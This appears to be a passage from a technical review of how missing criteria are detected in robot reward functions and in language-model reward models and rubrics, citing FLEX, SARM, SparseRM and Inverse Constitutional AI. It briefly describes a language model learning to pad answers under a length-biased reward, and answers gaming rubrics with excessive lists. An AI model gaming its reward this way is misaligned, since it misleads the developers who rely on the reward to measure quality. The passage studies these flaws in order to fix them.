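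A program can separate the examples perfectly and still omit something important. In the two-door task, the search often produced programs that ignored the order in which the agent should open the doors. In a sorting task, some programs rewarded picking up and dropping both objects, regardless of where the objects landed. Sapora and colleagues say that a suitable negative example easily fixes such errors, but a person must supply that example, or an agent trained on the faulty program must produce it by chance.

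### Code that runs and is still wrong

Feature code is shorter than a whole reward program, so a language model has fewer chances to make a mistake. Using GPT-4o for both methods, Chen and colleagues found that about 80% of first-round feature code ran without an error, compared with less than 50% of EUREKA's complete rewards. Much stronger models have appeared since and should make fewer coding errors, but code that runs can still compute the wrong thing.

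The sample code in FLEX's prompts averages a feature over all matching objects. Suppose a path enters the zone around the laptop, and the feature totals 0.2. If someone puts a phone at the far end of the table, the code divides the same 0.2 by two, which halves the penalty for holding coffee over the laptop. New demonstrations could correct the weight, but only after the robot had begun to act less cautiously.

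Another example is a reward program that Sapora and colleagues publish for setting a phone timer. It searches the instruction for digits and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none. If someone asked for "half an hour", the program would give full reward for a one-minute timer. A test set in which every instruction contains digits would never reveal this error.

An engineer can find both problems by reading the code, which is an advantage of coded features over those learned by a neural network. Most people who own a household robot won't read Python, so they need a check based on behaviour. A single feature trace might catch gross errors. The person would move the gripper away from the laptop, and the robot would check that the coded feature falls steadily. A trace with only one device on the table would miss the averaging problem.

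### Preferences that a model would not guess

ALGAE works only when the language model proposes the feature the person cares about. Suppose a laptop and a worn notebook lie side by side, and 19 out of 20 people would be protecting the laptop. A model that always proposes the laptop is right for 95% of people, but it is wrong every time for someone who treasures the notebook. FLEX is safer here than a method that has to infer the reason from two paths, because it uses typed corrections, which avoid the problem if the person mentions the notebook. But FLEX's later steps still rely on common sense, and GENERALIZE might extend the notebook feature to all paper, including old newspapers.

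Some preferences are also hard to put into words. If a person dislikes a movement without knowing why, feature traces or similarity judgements may work better than language. Other corrections concern a weight instead of a feature. "Stay even further away from the laptop" calls for a stronger weight or a wider zone, but FLEX uses corrections only to choose features and learns the weights from the demonstrations.

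Finally, the code can use only what the robot senses. FLEX assumes that every object comes with a list of properties, such as "metal" or "electronic". If a person minds the cup passing near their face only when the coffee is hot, but the robot can't measure temperature, the best available feature is distance to the face, whether the coffee is hot or cold. The robot would then take needless detours with cold coffee.

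### Whether a model notices that information is missing

The sufficiency check in FLEX depends on a language model's ability to recognise a gap in the feature set. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, tested a related ability in six open vision-language models. They made a simulated arm fail to pick up objects for reasons they had chosen, such as a weak grip or a slippery surface. The models received camera images and had to name the cause or answer that it could not be determined.

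For failed grasps, the images lacked most of the necessary information. A simple classifier identified the cause 98.6% of the time from force measurements, but the best image classifier did so only 54.5% of the time. When an object was hidden or absent, an image classifier was right 91% of the time. A model that recognised when the images lacked necessary information would answer more readily, or with more confidence, about hidden or absent objects than about failed grasps.

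None of the six models did so. One reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another always reported 100, even when it answered that the cause could not be determined. Refusals depended heavily on the order of the answer options. Moving the "cannot be determined" option from last place to first reduced refusal rates from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested this way. When the models received the force measurements as ten lines of text, four of the six did better than always guessing the most common cause. Even then, their stated confidence did not indicate when they were right.

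Pathak and Krishna tested fairly small models, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, rather than the strongest current ones, and diagnosing a slipped object is a different task from finding a missing feature. Still, their results are a reason not to rely on a model's stated confidence to decide whether a feature list is complete. The robot could compare the model's judgement with β, which comes from the person's behaviour. If β stays low while the sufficiency check finds nothing missing, the robot should ask the person.

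Pathak and Krishna recommend using measured accuracy and stated penalties to decide whether the robot should ask. In their example, a correct repair has a penalty of 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question has a penalty of 3 and gets a useful answer 80% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis is right with probability p, the average penalty is 11 − 10p for acting and 6 − 1.5p for asking, so the robot should ask whenever p is below about 0.59. With the same penalties and the 91.4% accuracy that the researchers measured for ADD, the robot would do better to edit the list without asking. But that accuracy was measured in grid worlds with ordinary preferences, and p could be close to zero for the owner of the treasured notebook.

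## Finding missing criteria in reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, which scores answers in place of human raters. Some reward models compute the score as a weighted sum of named criteria, or of features read from a neural network's activations. Such a reward model can lack a feature, just as a robot's reward function can. Suppose a reward model adds up scores for helpfulness, accuracy and length, but the raters also like a friendly tone. If friendlier answers tend to be longer, the reward model gives length too much weight (the omitted-variable bias described earlier), and a language model trained on this reward learns to pad its answers.

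The raters' choices still contain evidence about tone. If raters choose the friendlier answer in 62% of 400 pairs for which the known criteria predict an even split, the result is 4.8 standard errors from 50%. A criterion for tone would therefore improve the predictions, but someone has to think of tone before they can test it.

### How much the known criteria leave out

Prediction errors alone don't reveal a missing criterion, because raters are inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) gives examples of people rating identical items very differently, including an ordinary reply to "Hello". No criterion could predict such differences. A fairer test compares the criteria with a large neural network trained directly on the texts and the choices, which can't predict random errors in new data either. If the network predicts new choices better than the criteria do, the criteria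 leave out something that helps predict choices. This comparison replaces the hand-set threshold that a robot needs for β.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, made this comparison for 42 tasks, such as predicting which short stories get upvotes on Reddit. They used several algorithms to propose criteria from examples and had programs or language models score each text on them. They measured predictions by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen non-preferred one (0.5 is chance). For story upvotes, 8 criteria gave an AUC of 0.607, 144 criteria gave 0.665, and the full network reached 0.792. The 144 criteria achieved 57% of the network's improvement over chance.

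Part of this gap is misleading because the network can also use signals unrelated to quality, such as the time of a post. Correcting for 70 such variables lowered its AUC by 0.05. Spangher and colleagues estimate that correcting for all such signals would lower it to about 0.73, still well above the criteria's AUC.

The search might also have stopped too early. To check this, they used *capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by G, and a fraction μ of its proposals were new, the undiscovered criteria should add at most about

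G · μ / (1 − μ).

For example, if the last round added 0.004 and a fifth of its proposals were new, the limit is 0.001. For story upvotes, the estimated ceiling was 0.668, barely above the 0.665 already reached. The estimate assumes a search finds the most valuable criteria first, so it could be wrong if an important criterion is hard to think of.

Combining the same scores more flexibly, such as with neural networks or decision trees, did not help. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) similarly finds that no function of the criteria scores could explain much of the variation in evaluators' judgements, though some of that variation may be noise. The robot had the same problem when two paths had identical feature totals but only one passed the person's face.

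A good way to find missing criteria is to read texts that the network scores highly but the criteria do not. Two annotators read 50 such texts per task. In 62% of the texts they noted qualities of the writing itself, mostly clarity or a twist, and in 22% qualities relative to other texts, mostly novelty. The annotators could name these qualities but often found them hard to describe further, and language models had trouble detecting them. Adding "novelty" to the list may therefore not close the gap between the criteria and the network, because texts must also be scored reliably on it.

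### Reading features from a network's activations

Another approach takes candidate features from inside a language model. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to describe another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. For a vector of activations x, it computes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)) and x̂ = W_dec z + b,

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b to make the reconstruction x̂ as close as possible to x. Because only a few features can be active at once, many come to represent a recognisable topic or style.

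Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM this way. They trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the autoencoder has 65,536 features, at most 192 of which are active for any answer. They froze the encoder, discarded Llama's layers above the middle one, and fitted a linear reward Σ wᵢzᵢ to about 80,000 comparisons. GPT-4o described the features based on texts that activated them. For example, a feature for privacy and respectful communication had a positive weight, and one for harmful advice had a negative weight.

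An engineer can also edit these weights. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant, rewards rose for preferred answers to safety questions and hardly changed for other answers. The extracted features help the model, since replacing the trained encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the model's score on a standard benchmark from 73.6 to 68.4.

This comparison tests all the features together, so it doesn't show whether any particular criterion was missing. To test for tone, one could fit the reward twice, once with the weights of all tone features held at zero and once with those weights free, and compare the predictions on new choices. However, Zhang and colleagues also trained the layers below the frozen encoder. In such a test, these layers could learn to express tone through a feature that used to represent something else, so freezing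 them too would be safer.

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged and selects features by how often they occur in preferred and rejected answers. Each feature's score is the share of preferred answers that activate it minus the share of rejected answers that do, so a feature active in 30% of preferred answers and 10% of rejected ones scores 0.20. SparseRM keeps the 128 highest-scoring and 128 lowest-scoring features, measures how strongly an answer's activations point in each of these 256 directions, and trains a small neural network on the measurements. The table shows the percentage of held-out choices that SparseRM predicted correctly.

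| Input to the small network | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| All activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The selected directions are almost as accurate as the full activations, but random directions come within three percentage points. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the selected features are the ones raters care about. SparseRM also scores each feature separately, so if friendly answers tend to be long, it can select features for both tone and length even though raters care about only one.

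### Finding differences that predict choices

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, test whether a feature predicts choices beyond a criterion that is already known. They represent each answer as a vector and train a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers in a pair. It has only 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a second one applies the description to 300 new pairs. Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if these judgements correlate significantly with its actual values. They then fit

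P(first answer chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ),

where z is the value of the feature and ℓ is the difference in word count. Here β is a regression weight, not the Boltzmann model's β. If it differs significantly from zero, the feature predicts choices that length does not. To look for criteria missing from the opening example, one would add the differences in helpfulness and accuracy to the formula as well.

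Across seven datasets, the features predicted choices with an average AUC of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a fine-tuned reward model. The features thus achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over chance. In one dataset, some raters had explained their choices in writing. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features.

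A feature that significantly predicts raters' preferences can still be a proxy for the criterion they actually use. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Three quarters of the raters placed themselves at the political centre or left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain this. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. The raters apparently wanted relevant answers, and a reward model that penalised sustainability would wrongly mark down useful answers to someone who had asked about it.

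*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works with written principles from the start. A language model reads each pair of outputs and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. For every pair, it then uses each relevant principle to predict the rater's choice. It ranks principles by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and drops any that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, so it would miss a criterion that matters greatly but rarely comes up.

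To test whether the principles added information, Findeis and colleagues reversed all the choices in a dataset. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 34% of the reversed choices in a held-out set of 324. With principles learned from another 324, it agreed with 61%. In a smaller test on the original choices, the principles made little difference because the model already judged much as the raters did. A language model that scores answers may therefore apply a criterion missing from its principles, such as a preference for a friendly tone, so researchers should compare its predictions with and without a new principle.

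Counting votes also doesn't detect overlap. Two principles about politeness can both rank highly even if the second adds nothing to the first. To account for this, Movva and colleagues took each method's top ten features on each of five datasets and fit a regression on each set of ten, again controlling for length. Of their own 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. When both methods' features were in the same regression, 34 and 21 were still significant, so each method found criteria that the other had missed.

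### Extending a grading rubric

A *rubric* is a written list of criteria that a language model uses to grade answers. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics from human choices. A language model extracted 3,151 candidate criteria from 1,000 pairs of answers in one dataset, and the method merged and reduced these to 20. The first version favoured criteria that often distinguished the two answers in a pair. But a criterion such as brevity can distinguish many pairs and still favour the preferred answer only half the time. The second version therefore kept a criterion only if preferred answers scored higher on it often enough. Averaged over four datasets and three grading models, this change raised agreement with held-out human choices from 65.0% to 68.6%. With the smallest grading model, however, the improved rubric did worse than no rubric.

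*Auto-Rubric* (2025) also derives criteria from individual pairs, then compresses them into a small set that covers as much of the original pool as possible. But when Roy and colleagues audited this set, they found that an average of only 3% of its criteria applied to a given prompt, compared with 58% for the first version of their own rubric.

Other methods start from an existing rubric and look for gaps. *Rubricon* (2026) generates an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric and asks a reviewer what the answer still lacks. A language model turns valid omissions into new criteria, but ignores those that matter only for that answer's approach. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) has a model list the task's requirements, match each to an existing criterion, and add one criterion for the most important requirement left uncovered. An answer must be able to fail the new criterion while passing all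 the old ones, which rules out duplicates. The method also tests changes and rejects those that show no benefit.

Training can expose more missing criteria because it produces new kinds of answers, much as a robot's planner finds paths unlike those in its training data. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training. Some of these rewarded evidence, and others penalised attempts to score well with excessive lists and detail.

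When a model identifies missing rubric criteria by reading the task, it relies on common sense, as language models do when they propose features for robots. Common sense may easily be enough to catch a missing warning in a medical answer, but not to find out that a particular group of raters dislikes jokes.

### Where text differs from robotics

A household robot usually learns from one person or a few, but a reward model may learn from thousands of raters who want different things. Suppose half of them give friendly tone a weight of +1 and the other half give it −1. Their pooled choices split evenly, so the fitted weight is zero and tone seems irrelevant, although every rater cares about it. The filter that Roy and colleagues use would discard tone along with the criteria that nobody cares about.

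Movva and colleagues found such disagreements both between and within datasets. An informal tone made answers more likely to win on Reddit, but less likely to win in PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and controversial topics. To detect disagreement within a dataset, they gave each rater a separate weight for each feature and estimated how much the weights varied. The weights varied most for the use of paragraphs instead of bulleted lists. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Learning individual weights for this feature alone, from up to 16 conversations per rater, improved the AUC by up to 1.1%.

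More raters can also make criteria harder to state. Across 28 tasks, Spangher and colleagues found a larger gap between the criteria and the full network when more people took part in each judgement (correlation 0.46). Separate criteria for different subfields did not close the gap in the tasks they checked, so a simple mixture of groups with opposite tastes probably doesn't fully explain it.

Having many candidate features also makes it harder to distinguish real criteria from chance results. A robot may have three to ten features, while SARM has 65,536. If none of those mattered, testing each at the usual 5% level would still make about 3,300 appear significant. A standard correction for this many tests requires a result nearly five standard errors from zero. The preference for friendly answers in the opening example, at 4.8 standard errors, would easily pass among 32 features but narrowly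 fail among 65,536. A weaker preference, with raters choosing the friendlier answer 56% of the time, would need about 700 pairs to pass among 32 features and about 1,700 among 65,536.

Raters also rarely provide anything as specific as a push on a robot's arm. A choice between two long answers can reflect a dozen differences, and the rater may be unreachable by the time a developer notices that a criterion is missing. But text makes it easier to vary one feature at a time. A developer could have a language model rewrite an answer in a friendlier tone with the same content and length, then ask new raters to compare the two versions. If they show no overall preference, either tone was correlated with something else the original raters preferred, or the new raters disagree with one another. Asking each rater for several such comparisons would help distinguish these explanations.
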